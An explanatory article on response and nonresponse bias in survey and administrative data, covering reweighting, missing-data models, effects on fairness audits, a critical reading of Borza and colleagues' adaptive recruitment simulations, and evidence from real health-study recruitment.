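# Response bias in survey and administrative data: how unequal willingness to respond changes training samples and fairness audits

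## How unequal response changes a dataset

Response bias is a distortion in a dataset that occurs because some people are more likely than others to be included. Surveys, medical studies and administrative records depend partly on people's choices, such as whether to return a questionnaire, enrol in a trial, see a doctor, or tick a box for race on a form. When members of one group do these things more often than members of another, the first group's share of the data exceeds its share of the population. Averages can also be wrong if the people who respond differ from those who don't in whatever the survey measures.

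Before the 1936 US presidential election, the magazine *The Literary Digest* mailed 10 million questionnaires, got 2.38 million back, and forecast that Alf Landon would win with 57% of the vote. Franklin Roosevelt beat him in a landslide. Later research attributed the error mainly to differences between people who returned the questionnaire and people who did not, although the mailing list also represented the electorate poorly. Predictive systems now learn from data with similar gaps, and auditors use such data to check whether those systems treat groups alike.

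Psychologists use "response bias" to mean systematic inaccuracy in people's answers. Weisstein's encyclopedia entry, *Response Bias*, says this can come from the wording of a question, the interviewer's behaviour, a faulty memory or the wish to give a socially acceptable reply. The entry uses "nonresponse bias" for sampled people who never answer. In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, a machine-learning study, Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) use "response bias" to mean that certain groups appear in the data at disproportionately high or low rates. One of their examples is law schools, most of which have a much smaller share of ethnic minorities than the population does. "Response" in this sense covers any way of getting into the data, not just answering a questionnaire.

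*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between label bias and selection bias in training data. Label bias occurs when everyone is in the dataset but some records have the wrong outcome. The paper's example is a US health-care algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, although less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. In selection bias, the records in the dataset are accurate but others are missing. Response bias is a form of selection bias.

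Unit non-response means that the collector has no data from a person, while item non-response means that the person's record exists but lacks an answer, such as race. Unit non-response can be large enough to matter for public statistics. The National Research Council's chapter *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a Belgian health survey with a 61.4% response rate whose figure for poor health was 19% below that of the national census, which had a 96.5% response rate.

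A skewed dataset can distort both training and auditing. Developers train a predictive model by adjusting it until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes, and a group with few records has little effect on the fit. A fairness audit compares a finished system's decisions or errors across groups such as race or sex. Item non-response is a particular problem for auditors, who cannot assign a person to a group without the label. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) treats demographic information as part of the measurement because the pattern of missing labels changes the disparities that an audit reports.

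Auditors compute their measures separately for each group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) defines the selection rate as the share of a group that the system selects or flags, whatever their true outcome. The true positive rate is the share flagged among those who have the outcome, such as the sick patients a diagnostic tool catches. The false positive rate is the share flagged among those who do not have it. AUC is the chance that the system gives a random person with the outcome a higher score than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, calculates AUC within each group and then takes the difference between groups.

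### The size of the bias

Survey statisticians treat willingness to respond as a number. Every person in the population has a response probability, p, which is the chance that they end up in the data if someone approaches them, and an outcome, y, which is 1 for people who have the illness or opinion in question and 0 for everyone else. The expected number of respondents is proportional to the average of p, and the expected number of respondents with the outcome to the average of p times y. The mean among respondents is therefore about mean(py) / mean(p). Subtract the true mean, mean(y), and the remainder is the bias:

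bias ≈ Cov(p, y) / mean(p)

The covariance in the numerator is positive when people with the outcome are more likely to respond, negative when they are less likely to, and zero when response probability and the outcome have no linear relation. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, writes it as the correlation of p and y multiplied by their standard deviations, and shows that one formula covers both random samples with some refusals and web surveys that anyone can join.

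Non-response does not bias an average if everyone has the same probability of responding, or if that probability is unrelated to the outcome. It only makes the sample smaller. Otherwise, a lower response rate allows a larger bias. Bethlehem calculates that at a response rate of 60%, which was typical of Statistics Netherlands' random samples, the bias cannot exceed about 0.8 standard deviations of the outcome. A large sample does not protect against this bias. The 2006 Dutch web survey 21minuten.nl had about 170,000 self-selected participants, but they made up only 1.3% of the country's 12.8 million adults, so the maximum bias was 8.6 standard deviations.

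Real surveys seldom come near these worst cases. The National Research Council reports a compilation of 59 studies by Groves and Peytcheva that found very little correlation between non-response rates and measured bias. In a comparison of two opinion surveys, one with a 25% response rate and the other with 50%, 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable. The formula explains how this can happen. If every person's response probability falls by half, the covariance and the mean both halve, so the bias stays the same. Bias comes from differences in response probability between people, relative to the average, and these can be small even when the response rate is very low.

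### One skew with two possible causes

In a hypothetical population, group A makes up 80% and group B 20%. In group A, 40% of members respond, and 10% of all members have the outcome. In group B, 20% respond, and 30% of all members have the outcome. The true rate across the population is 14%.

Suppose a collector approaches 10,000 people. Group A has 8,000 members, of whom 3,200 respond, and 320 of them have the outcome. Group B has 2,000 members, of whom 400 respond, and 120 of them have the outcome. B makes up 20% of the population but 11.1% of the respondents. (In the notation of Borza and colleagues, the response factor λ is 2, because members of the majority respond at twice the rate.) The estimated rate is 440 out of 3,600, or 12.2%, which is 1.8 percentage points below the population rate of 14%. The covariance formula gives the same shortfall: −0.0064 divided by 0.36 is −0.018.

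The standard correction is reweighting, which counts each respondent in inverse proportion to their estimated probability of responding. People in A had a 40% chance of responding, so each A respondent counts as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 people. People in B had a 20% chance, so each B respondent counts as 5. The 320 A respondents and 120 B respondents with the outcome then represent 800 and 600 people, or 1,400 in 10,000, which brings the estimate back to 14%.

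In practice, a data collector has to estimate the response probabilities. Bethlehem estimates them from characteristics that a population register records for both respondents and non-respondents. Without such a register, the collector can use poststratification, which weights each group to match its known share of the population. In this example, the result is identical. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026), a review, adds that most surveys include a few "hardcore nonrespondents" whose probability of responding is effectively zero. Weighting cannot make up for their absence because there are no respondents of that kind to count more heavily.

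The groups and their overall response rates can stay the same while only the reason B members don't respond changes. Suppose B members with the outcome respond at 6% and those without it at 26%, perhaps because the outcome is an illness that makes a clinic visit difficult, or a debt that people would rather not discuss. Then 36 of B's 600 members with the outcome respond, and 364 of the other 1,400 do. The total is again 400, so B is still 11.1% of the respondents, and the weights are still 2.5 and 5.

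| | B responds at 20%, whatever the outcome | B responds at 6% with the outcome, 26% without |
|---|---|---|
| B's share of respondents | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| B respondents with the outcome | 120 of 400 (30%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |
| Estimate before reweighting | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| Estimate after reweighting | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| True rate | 14.0% | 14.0% |

Reweighting gives B its proper size, but B's respondents still don't represent its nonrespondents. It also moves the estimate slightly further from the truth, because it gives more weight to the group whose figures are least accurate. Favier and colleagues give the general rule. If selection depends only on group and outcome, it multiplies the odds of the outcome within a group by the ratio of the response rates for people with and without that outcome. B's true odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 6/26 gives 0.099, which corresponds to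 a rate of 9%.

The collector sees only 36 cases among 400 B respondents and cannot tell from the data that anything is wrong. A population in which only 9% of B had the outcome, and every B member had a 20% chance of responding, would produce the same numbers, and for that population 9.8% would be the correct answer. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) makes the standard statistical point that it is impossible to validate an assumed model of missingness against the data, because the check requires the missing data. Detecting the problem therefore requires outside information, such as a follow-up of non-respondents or an administrative source with better coverage.

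### Three causal models

Survey methodologists have names for these situations. In *How many federal employees are not satisfied?*, Auerbach (2025) matches each of three causal models of non-response from Robert Groves and colleagues to a class in the statistical theory of missing data, which goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

In the separate-causes model, the causes of response are unrelated to the causes of the outcome, so the plain average of the respondents is a fair estimate. Auerbach pairs this model with data missing completely at random, which Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, illustrate with a school study of obesity in which some students accidentally lose their questionnaires. The pairing is slightly inexact because Mohan and Pearl require missingness to be independent of every variable in the data, including group membership. If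 A and B both had an outcome rate of 14%, their unequal response would still reduce B to 11.1% of the respondents and violate that requirement, but the estimate of 14% would be correct.

Common-cause non-response links response and outcome only through other characteristics. In the school study, teenagers above a certain age rebel and refuse to give their weight, and age also affects obesity, but the school has everyone's age on file. Among students of the same age, those who answer resemble those who do not. Statisticians call such data missing at random. Mohan and Pearl report that several authors have criticised this term as a misnomer, because the missingness is random only after accounting for the recorded characteristics. The case in which B members respond at 20% whatever their outcome is another example. Group membership is the common cause there, so reweighting by group restores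 14%.

The third model is outcome-driven non-response, which methodologists call the survey variable cause model. One example is obese students who do not report their weight because they are embarrassed. Another is the B members who respond at 6% or 26% depending on their outcome. In this model the data are missing not at random, and *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) notes that without further assumptions the observed data do not determine the quantities of interest.

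In a 2005 US survey on adult education, women responded more often than men, and weighting by sex resolved the problem, according to the National Research Council. Conventional weights cannot correct the excess of volunteers in surveys of volunteering, because people who volunteer are more likely to respond than others in the same demographic group. This excess probably grew as response rates fell, which may explain why volunteering appeared not to decline when other measures of community involvement did.

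Volunteering itself may not make people answer surveys. A sociable or public-spirited temperament might be a common cause of both. But no register lists temperament, and reweighting cannot correct for an unrecorded common cause, just as it cannot correct for response driven by the outcome itself. Auerbach's pairing of the common-cause model with data missing at random holds only if the collector has data on all the relevant characteristics. Mohan and Pearl show that data can sometimes contradict a missing-at-random model, but a model that passes such a test may still be false.

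In *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, Sverchkov observes that most adjustment methods assume, explicitly or implicitly, that data are missing at random, but that in many practical situations the probability of responding depends on the outcome even after accounting for known characteristics. Auerbach suspects that this is true of the US government's survey of its own employees. Lafférs and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, corrected a set of survey answers for outcome-driven non-response and found that the correction was substantial for a few attitudes and negligible for most. Survey organisations normally apply a single set of weights to all the questions in a survey, so weights that work for one question can fail for another.

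Reweighting can also make a nearly correct figure much worse. Auerbach describes a hypothetical workforce in which half the employees are dissatisfied and half are supervisors. Dissatisfied supervisors make up 10% of the workforce but 45% of respondents, while dissatisfied non-supervisors make up 40% of the workforce but only 2% of respondents. These errors nearly cancel, so 47% of respondents say they are dissatisfied, close to the true 50%. Poststratifying by supervisory status gives equal weight to the dissatisfaction rates among responding supervisors (50%) and responding non-supervisors (20%), which lowers the estimate to 35% and increases the error from 3 points to 15. This happens because dissatisfaction and engagement with surveys both affect who becomes a supervisor, so grouping people by that status creates a link between the two that was barely there before.

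### What the cause does to an audit

The cause of non-response also determines which fairness measures an auditor can trust. When B members respond at a rate of 20% regardless of their outcome or other characteristics, the respondents are a small but representative sample of B. Every measure for B is then right on average, but less precise. *KAISEN* points out that the true positive rate is calculated only from positive cases, so its precision for B depends on the 120 respondents who have the outcome, not on all 400 who answered.

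Non-response that depends only on group and outcome can change a fixed model's selection rate within each group, but not its true positive rate, false positive rate or AUC. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove this result for a model that moves from one population to another, where the outcome becomes more or less common within a group but people with a given outcome keep the same characteristics. The same mathematics applies to this kind of non-response because it also changes only the mix of outcomes within each group.

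Suppose a system flags 80% of people with the outcome and 10% of people without it, in both groups. In the full population, it selects 17% of A (0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 10%) and 31% of B. If B's respondents have an outcome rate of only 9% because people with the outcome were less likely to respond, the audit finds a selection rate of 16.3% for B. The audit then shows the system selecting B slightly less often than A, when it actually selects B 14 percentage points more often. The error rates in the same audit would still be correct on average, although B's true positive rate would now be based on only 36 people. If response also varied with the characteristics the system uses for prediction, the error rates could be wrong too.

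"Causal" has a second meaning in this literature. In feedback non-response, which Borza and colleagues call a causal distribution shift, the data collector's earlier sampling changes who responds later. This requires at least two rounds of sampling, whereas outcome-driven non-response can bias a survey that runs only once. They give the example of paid trials, where people may change their behaviour to be selected. *Adaptive Recruitment Resource Allocation to Improve Cohort Representativeness in Participatory Biomedical Datasets* (2024) uses "causal biases" more broadly, for any systematic drift in a recruitment site's make-up, whether from recruitment or the passage of time.

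## A simulated study that recruits from many sites

Large research programmes often recruit from several places at once, such as hospitals in different cities, and can change where they recruit as results come in. Borza and colleagues simulated this process to test how unequal willingness to respond affects the final dataset and whether a recruiting algorithm can compensate for it. Unlike researchers running a real survey, they set the response bias themselves and knew the true composition of every site.

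In the model, a data collector has m sites and T rounds. Each round, the collector chooses a site or a mix of sites and receives k people. The sites have different mixes of groups, which the collector doesn't know at the start. The aim is to match a target vector, v, which lists the desired share of the dataset for each attribute. The closer the dataset's actual shares are to v, the more representative it is. In one example, the target is 30% male and 70% young. A dataset that is 25% male and 60% young misses by 5 and 10 percentage points, and adding these differences gives a distance of 0.15. The experiments used Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), which gives about 0.11 for the same dataset.

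This measure treats each attribute separately. A dataset of half young men and half old women would perfectly match a target of half male and half young. Borza and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset can have the right averages and still differ substantially from the population.

### Weighting the people at a site

The response factor λ sets how much more likely majority members are to respond, and it applies at γ of the m sites. A λ of 1 means no bias, and values below 1 favour minority groups. A collector who finds out which sites are biased can avoid them if γ is half of m, but not if γ equals m, because every site is then biased.

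To put this into practice, Borza and colleagues convert λ to b = λ/(1 + λ) and give each person at an affected site a sampling weight. For each attribute, a is 1 if the person belongs to the larger group and 0 if they belong to the smaller one. The weight is a sum over the attributes:

weight = Σ (b·a + (1 − b)(1 − a))²

Each attribute therefore adds b² for a majority member and (1 − b)² for a minority member. If λ is 4, b is 0.8, and the two amounts are 0.64 and 0.04. With two attributes, such as age and sex, the weights are:

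| Person belongs to | Weight | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both majority groups | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 | 16 |
| One majority and one minority group | 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 8.5 |
| Both minority groups | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 1 |

The formula for these weights gives someone in every majority group λ², or 16, times the weight of someone in every minority group, which matches neither of the descriptions that Borza and colleagues give. The main text describes majority members as λ times likelier to appear, which would be 4 times. The appendix puts the ratio between the same two people at dλ², or 32, where d is the number of attributes, but d multiplies both weights and so cancels out. Leaving out the squares, or taking the square root of the sum, would have given λ.

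This difference changes the makeup of the sample. At a site where 70% of people belong to the majority on a single attribute, majority members make up 90.3% of the sample (2.8 / 3.1) if they are 4 times as likely to respond as minority members, and 97.4% (11.2 / 11.5) if they are 16 times as likely. The study tested values of λ from 0.1 to 10, which under this formula correspond to weight ratios from 1/100 to 100.

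With several attributes, the skew on each one is much weaker, because the other attributes add to everybody's weight. Suppose a site has two unrelated attributes, each with a 70% majority, and λ is again 4. The average weight is 1.10 for people in the majority on the first attribute and 0.50 for people in the minority, a ratio of only 2.2, and the majority's share rises to 83.7%. With three such attributes, the ratio is 1.6. The datasets in the study record between two and four sensitive characteristics, so the same λ can produce a different amount of bias in each. The results show what happens as response becomes more unequal, but a λ of 4 in this simulation does not correspond to a fourfold difference in a real survey's response rates.

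### Feedback from earlier sampling

The response factor stays fixed throughout a run. To simulate feedback non-response, Borza and colleagues update each person's response probability after sampling a site:

p_post = p_pre^(1 + αρ)

In this formula, ρ is the fraction of the round's recruits who come from the site, and α is the strength of the feedback. Raising a probability to a power greater than 1 lowers it, and lowers small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones, so the relative gap between groups grows. The table shows this for a site where majority members start with a response probability of 80% and minority members with 40%, with α equal to 1 and all recruits coming from that site in every round.

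| Times the site has been sampled | Majority | Minority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| 1 | 64% | 16% | 4 |
| 2 | 41% | 2.6% | 16 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.07% | 256 |

Both groups become less willing to respond, but the simulation still recruits 40 people per round, so only the ratio between their willingness levels affects the dataset. Spreading recruitment across many sites slows the growth of this ratio. If a quarter of the round's recruits came from this site, the exponent would be 1.25 and the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.4 instead of to 4.

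The table applies the formula to the most recent probability each time, which is the natural reading of the main text. The appendix instead multiplies together one factor for each time the site is sampled, and every factor uses the initial probability. After n rounds spent entirely at one site, the exponent is (1 + α)^n on the first reading and n(1 + α) on the second. When α is 1, the two readings agree for the first two rounds, but after the third, a starting ratio of 2 becomes 256 on the first reading and 64 on the second. When α is 0.1, ten rounds turn the same starting ratio into about 6 on the first reading and about 2,000 on the second. The main text's version is probably the intended one, because the appendix formula, taken literally, widens the gap even when α is 0 and there should be no feedback.

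*Adaptive Recruitment Resource Allocation to Improve Cohort Representativeness in Participatory Biomedical Datasets*, a related simulation by several of the same researchers, avoids this ambiguity. It applies the exponent to each group's current share of a site's respondents, then rescales the shares to add up to 1 before the next round. Its feedback factor, κ, corresponds to 1 + α. κ can also be less than 1, in which case recruiting at a site draws in more of the groups that are small there, as might happen if a study gained a community's trust.

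### How the recruiting algorithms work

Choosing sites is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. With each pull, the gambler learns about one machine's payout but uses up a turn that could have gone to another. A recruiter likewise has to divide a limited number of rounds between learning about sites and using the ones that already look good.

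Borza and colleagues propose an algorithm called Prior-based Bayesian Representative Sampling, or PBRS. It works as follows:

1. The collector starts with an estimate of each site's composition, perhaps from published statistics, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
2. In each round, the algorithm draws one plausible composition for every site. The draws vary more for poorly understood sites, so these sometimes look promising enough to try.
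3. It calculates how much closer the dataset would come to the target if the next recruits had that composition, and picks the site with the largest improvement.
4. The collector recruits there, adds the new people to the dataset, and updates the estimate for that site.

An optional setting gives recruits from minority groups extra influence on the estimates, especially in the early rounds, so the algorithm searches harder for sites where members of these groups respond.

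D-PBRS, the distributed version, can divide the places in a round among several sites. For example, it might fill 40 places with 30 people from one site and 10 from another. It can therefore combine sites whose imbalances offset each other, and each round provides information about more than one site.

### Results of the simulations

The researchers took real records of law students, intensive care patients, borrowers and Texas government employees, and grouped them into sites by school, hospital, US state or office. Each test used 20 sites, with some duplicated if a dataset had fewer than 20. Each run recruited 2,000 people, 40 in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results of 100 runs. They compared PBRS and D-PBRS with three existing bandit algorithms, random choice, and a benchmark that was given every site's true composition and always picked the best single site for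 the next round.

Without response bias, all the algorithms performed similarly. D-PBRS was the best of the algorithms without full information and often came close to the benchmark. Strong response bias in either direction made the final datasets less representative, but D-PBRS still consistently outperformed the existing algorithms, as did PBRS to a lesser extent.

These tests measured representativeness against a target of 50% for every attribute, whatever the population looked like. At a site with a single attribute and a 70% majority, a λ of about 0.65 would produce an even split under the study's weights and so improve the score. A λ of 0.1 would reduce the majority to 2.3% of the sample, far below the target. The harm from bias towards minorities therefore comes from overshooting an even split, and a mild bias would help.

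For the feedback tests, the researchers set λ to 2 and varied α from 0.1 to 10. Representativeness declined as α rose, and the new algorithms kept a smaller advantage. Feedback weakens adaptive recruiting because the algorithm learns a site's composition from people who have already joined, and that information goes out of date as the site changes. The algorithm also returns to the sites it judges best, so those sites deteriorate most. An α of 10 is extreme because recruiting entirely from one site for a single round turns a ratio of 2 into 2,048.

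*Adaptive Recruitment Resource Allocation to Improve Cohort Representativeness in Participatory Biomedical Datasets* simulated recruiting 10,000 people from nine US health systems over 20 quarterly rounds, with the aim of matching the composition of the US population. Strong feedback eliminated the advantage of adaptive recruitment. An adaptive algorithm that started with no knowledge of the sites beat non-adaptive strategies only when κ was between about 0.85 and 1.25. With full knowledge of the initial demographics, the range was about 0.8 to 1.05, because the algorithm relied too heavily on information that was no longer true. The non-adaptive strategies included an equal split among all nine sites, which limits feedback. If κ is 1.25, a 70% majority at one site grows to 93% after five rounds of recruiting only there, but to only 81% after all 20 rounds with an equal split.

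The same simulation shows how well adaptive recruiting can work without feedback. The researchers measured the difference between the recruited cohort and the population with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The fully informed algorithm reached 0.116, compared with 0.120 for the single most representative site, so a well-chosen mix of less representative sites can match the population more closely than the best site alone. The algorithm that had to learn about the sites while recruiting reached 0.126. But if all groups were equally willing to join, no mix of these sites could produce a cohort that was more than 2.6% Asian, because Asian people made up at most 2.6% of the patients at any of the nine health systems. In the study's figures, they made up 6.5% of the US population.

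### Response gaps in real recruitment

A threefold difference in response has occurred in a real study. *NHS-Galleri trial* (Swanton, Bachtiar and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a blood test for cancer that invited about 1.5 million people in England aged 50 to 77 and enrolled 142,924. Among people invited from central health service lists, the trial sent 9.7 invitations for every White participant, 28.2 for every Asian participant and 32.8 for every Black participant. White people who were invited were therefore 2.9 times as likely to enrol as Asian people and 3.4 times as likely as Black people. The gap by deprivation was larger, from 4.6 invitations per participant in the least deprived fifth of areas to 21.5 in the most deprived. The ethnic ratios are approximate, because the researchers knew participants' ethnicity but had to use the make-up of each doctor's surgery to estimate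 the ethnicity of the people invited. The figures also don't separate ethnicity from deprivation.

Other studies find almost no gap once researchers have spoken to people. *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?* reviews 20 studies that reported consent rates by race or ethnicity, covering more than 70,000 people, most of them in the United States. In the three studies that involved only interviews or other research without a treatment, 82.2% of African Americans, 83.5% of non-Hispanic whites and 86.1% of Hispanic people agreed to take part. These results put λ close to 1.

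Both findings can be right, because responding involves several steps. In *Response to Electronic Health Record Patient Portal–Based Clinical Study Invitations*, Navar, Esselink and colleagues (2025) tracked 84,062 messages from a Texas medical centre inviting patients to join studies. Only 34.8% of recipients opened the message, and 21.3% of those expressed interest. Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to open it, but those who did were about as likely as other patients to express interest. Black patients who expressed interest were less likely to be enrolled. A single λ combines all these differences, but they need different remedies. A recruiter can make up for unopened messages by sending more invitations, but has to look at the enrolment process to find out why interested people drop out.

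Willingness to respond also varies with factors other than demographics, such as how often people use health care. *Transforming research recruitment* covers 23,700 patients invited to studies through a similar system. White patients had 1.7 times the odds of responding and non-Hispanic patients 1.9 times, where a reply declining the invitation counted as a response. Patients with at least five health-care encounters a year had 2.2 times the odds of those with one or none. The simulation's weights depend only on attributes such as race, age and sex, so they don't account for health-care use. In a health study, this difference could matter more than the demographic ones, because people who see doctors often are likely to be less healthy, and reweighting by race would not correct for that.

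### Evidence for feedback

There is less evidence that recruiting changes who responds later. *Participation Dynamics in Population-Based Longitudinal HIV Surveillance in Rural South Africa* reports on a survey that repeatedly returned to the same population. By the ninth round of a person's participation record, the odds that fieldworkers could contact them were 0.30 times the first-round odds, and the odds that they consented were 0.18 times the first-round odds. Study fatigue may explain part of this decline.

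Such a decline can widen the relative gap between groups even if it reduces everyone's odds of consenting by the same proportion. Suppose two groups initially consent at rates of 80% and 40%, and the odds in both fall to 0.18 times their original level. The rates become about 42% and 11%, and the ratio between them rises from 2 to nearly 4. The simulation's rule would produce the same widening over eight rounds with an α of about 0.09, just below the lowest value that Borza and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the starting rates are invented and the South African survey kept asking the same people, whereas the simulated collector mostly meets new people at the same site. Even so, it suggests that the milder feedback settings are more plausible.

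Data from *All of Us*, a US programme building a national health database, seem to show little change, but the test used may have been too weak to detect real trends. *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage* (Borza, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined recruitment at 50 sites between 2017 and 2022. For each site, the researchers tested whether the share of recruits from each demographic group followed a trend over time. They found a statistically significant trend in only 0.233% of cases and concluded that most of the variation was random. At the 5% threshold they used, however, chance alone should produce significant results in about 5% of cases. The programme also didn't deliberately push any site far beyond its usual recruitment, which is when feedback would matter most.

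### Adaptive recruitment in practice

The same researchers then simulated what *All of Us* could have achieved by reallocating its recruiting effort every three months. They gave their algorithm two goals: to resemble the US population, and to have enough people in small groups, which they called coverage. The goals conflict because a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 Americans would contain only 18 people aged 85 or over. On average, the simulated cohort resembled the population more closely than the real one (a divergence of 0.151, against 0.183) and had better coverage. Members of racial and ethnic minorities made up 46.7% of the simulated cohort, compared with 45.2% of the actual participants.

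These gains are probably overstated. Borza and colleagues based each site's simulated recruits on the people who had really joined there, so the algorithm's choices could not change the mix of people recruited at a site. Yet the algorithm sometimes assigned a site about ten times as many recruits as had really joined there. The researchers warn that recruiting on this scale may not be feasible and could change who responds.

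NHS-Galleri was a real trial that used adaptive recruitment. *Dynamic data-enabled stratified sampling for trial invitations with application in NHS-Galleri* describes a computer programme that chose which groups to invite, aiming to make the participants adequately representative and to allow for the tendency of healthier people to volunteer. The trial team reviewed enrolment every week and adjusted the invitations. Swanton and colleagues report that 46% of the centrally sent invitations went to people at surgeries in the most deprived fifth of areas, and that people from such areas made up 23% of participants, slightly more than their 21% share of the regions where the trial recruited.

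The trial was less successful at matching the population's ethnic mix. Black people made up 1.4% of participants but 2.8% of England's population aged 50 and over, and Asian people made up 3.3% of participants but 5.3% of that population. The central lists did not record ethnicity, so the algorithm could only target surgeries with diverse patients, and it began doing so in week 35 of a 46-week recruitment period. In South East London, where 18.5% of the population in this age range was Black, an estimated 25.1% of invitations went to Black people, but they made up only 8.9% of those who enrolled. An adaptive algorithm needs to know which group a person belongs to before inviting them, or at least soon afterwards. The simulated collectors always learned this at the end of each round.

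### When matching the population is the wrong goal

All of these algorithms try to bring the dataset's composition close to a target. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) shows that this can be wasteful if the collector is going to reweight the data anyway. In its example, a researcher with $1,000 wants to estimate the average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. A rural clinic has the same 25% share of active people and charges $2 per measurement. An urban clinic charges $1, but 80% of its patients are active. Spending everything at the rural clinic gives 500 measurements that match the state. The best plan takes 424 measurements from the rural clinic and 152 from the urban one, which makes about 40% of the sample active, and then weights each group to its true share.

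The study compares plans by their effective sample size, which is the number of people a perfectly matched sample would need to give an equally precise estimate. This equals the actual sample size divided by a sum over all groups, where each group's term is its squared population share divided by its sample share. The matched plan has an effective size of 500, the best plan about 529, and a plan that uses only the urban clinic about 346. The best plan's gain over matching is modest here and depends on the prices.

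The same calculation shows how much unequal response reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a collector recruits 2,000 people from the earlier site with a 70% majority, then reweights them to the site's true composition. If majority members are 4 times as likely to respond as minority members, the reweighted sample is about as informative as 1,360 people whose composition already matches the site's. If they are 16 times as likely, that number falls to about 510.

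This holds only if people in the same group have the same distribution of outcomes wherever they were recruited, which Harding and colleagues assume. The λ weights are consistent with this assumption within a site because they depend only on group membership, but the choice of site can violate it, since older patients at one hospital may be sicker than those at another. If an algorithm reaches its target for older patients by recruiting heavily from one hospital, its sample will also reflect whatever is peculiar to that hospital's patients.

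## What a changed group share does to a trained classifier

After the recruiting simulations, Borza and colleagues trained classifiers on datasets in which they varied a group's share of the records from 0% to 100%. More representative training data rarely produced fairer classifiers, meaning ones that work about equally well for each group, although the researchers had expected it to.

### Training on every mix of two groups

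In each experiment, the researchers used one characteristic, such as age, to divide the records into two groups, above and below the average. They set aside a quarter of the records for testing and drew 2,000 training records from the rest. They repeated this for 200 group shares, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and for four splits of the data.

They fitted two kinds of model on each training set. Logistic regression multiplies each of a person's features by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The models predicted outcomes such as recovery in intensive care or repayment of a loan, without access to the sensitive characteristics. They measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' AUCs on the test records.

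In the intensive-care data, when the researchers picked training records at random within each group, a group's AUC rose or held steady as its share of the training data grew, though the gains were often small. Age was the only characteristic for which some share gave both groups the same AUC. For ethnicity and gender, one group had better predictions at every share. In the data on Texas government employees, a larger share of Black employees did not always improve predictions for them, but predictions for one of the two sexes did improve as its share grew.

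The pattern changed when the researchers reached the same shares by choosing hospitals. Raising one ethnic group or gender above its share of the test data then lowered AUC for everyone, including the group that had gained records. The fully informed benchmark and the D-PBRS algorithm gave nearly the same results, so Borza and colleagues attribute the harm to site-based recruiting itself. The harm probably occurs because reaching an unusual share means relying on a few hospitals with unusual patients.

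The researchers also tried sampling for fairness directly, by repeatedly adding records from whichever group had the lower AUC. This kept the gaps small but often over-sampled the majority group. Equalising performance requires extra records from the group that is harder to predict, which may not be the smaller group.

Adult Income, a set of US census records often used in fairness research, was the clearest case of group share making little difference. The task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. AUC and true positive rates differed significantly by race, age and gender, and changing the shares in steps of 5 percentage points had little effect except at 0% and 100%. The size of the training sets may partly explain this. They were as large as the smaller group allowed, roughly 13,000 records for gender, so even a set with 5% women included more than 600 women.

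Borza and colleagues varied the complexity of their boosted-tree models, using depths from 1 to 8 and from 1 to 500 trees. In Adult Income, more complex models generally had smaller group differences in AUC, true positive rate and true negative rate, whatever the group shares, and overall accuracy tended to improve. The most complex models (at least 200 trees with a depth of 5 or more) lost some AUC, but most of the gain in fairness came at lower complexity. Complexity made no significant difference in a couple of other comparisons, which used records of law students and of community crime rates.

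### A formula for the error gap

Borza and colleagues explain the limited effect of group share with a theorem about a very simple classifier. It has one feature, x, and predicts the outcome for anyone whose x is above a cut-off. In group g, a person really has the outcome if x + ε ≥ θ, where θ is the group's true cut-off and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. A larger σ means that x reveals less about the outcome. The proof has four steps:

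1. The classifier sets each group's cut-off at the average x of that group's n training records.
2. That average varies around θ from one training set to another, with a standard deviation of σ/√n.
3. A normally distributed quantity lies, on average, √(2/π) (about 0.8) standard deviations from its centre, so the cut-off misses θ by an average of √(2/π) × σ/√n.
4. The proof treats each group's error as proportional to this distance and subtracts one from the other.

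The result is:

expected error gap = √(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

Suppose σ is 1 in both groups, and the training set has 200 minority records and 1,800 majority records. The gap between their error terms is 0.80 × (0.0707 − 0.0236), or about 0.038. Equal numbers would bring it to zero. If the minority's outcomes are three times as noisy, a zero gap requires n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁² = 9, so the minority would need 90% of the sample. Moving from 1,000 records each to 1,800 minority and 200 majority records would close the gap mostly by making predictions worse for the majority. The majority's error term would rise from 0.025 to 0.056, while the minority's would fall from 0.076 to 0.056.

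The formula rests on some doubtful steps. It sets the cut-off at the average x, which ignores the recorded outcomes and is right only if about half the group has the outcome. In Adult Income, about 31% of men and 11% of women have the higher income. The proof also defines σ as noise in the outcomes but uses it as the spread of x. It never works out the constant that converts distance into error, so 0.038 is a distance on the scale of x, not 3.8 percentage points of error. Each group also has its own cut-off, so one group's records never improve predictions for the other, whereas the experiments trained a single model on both groups.

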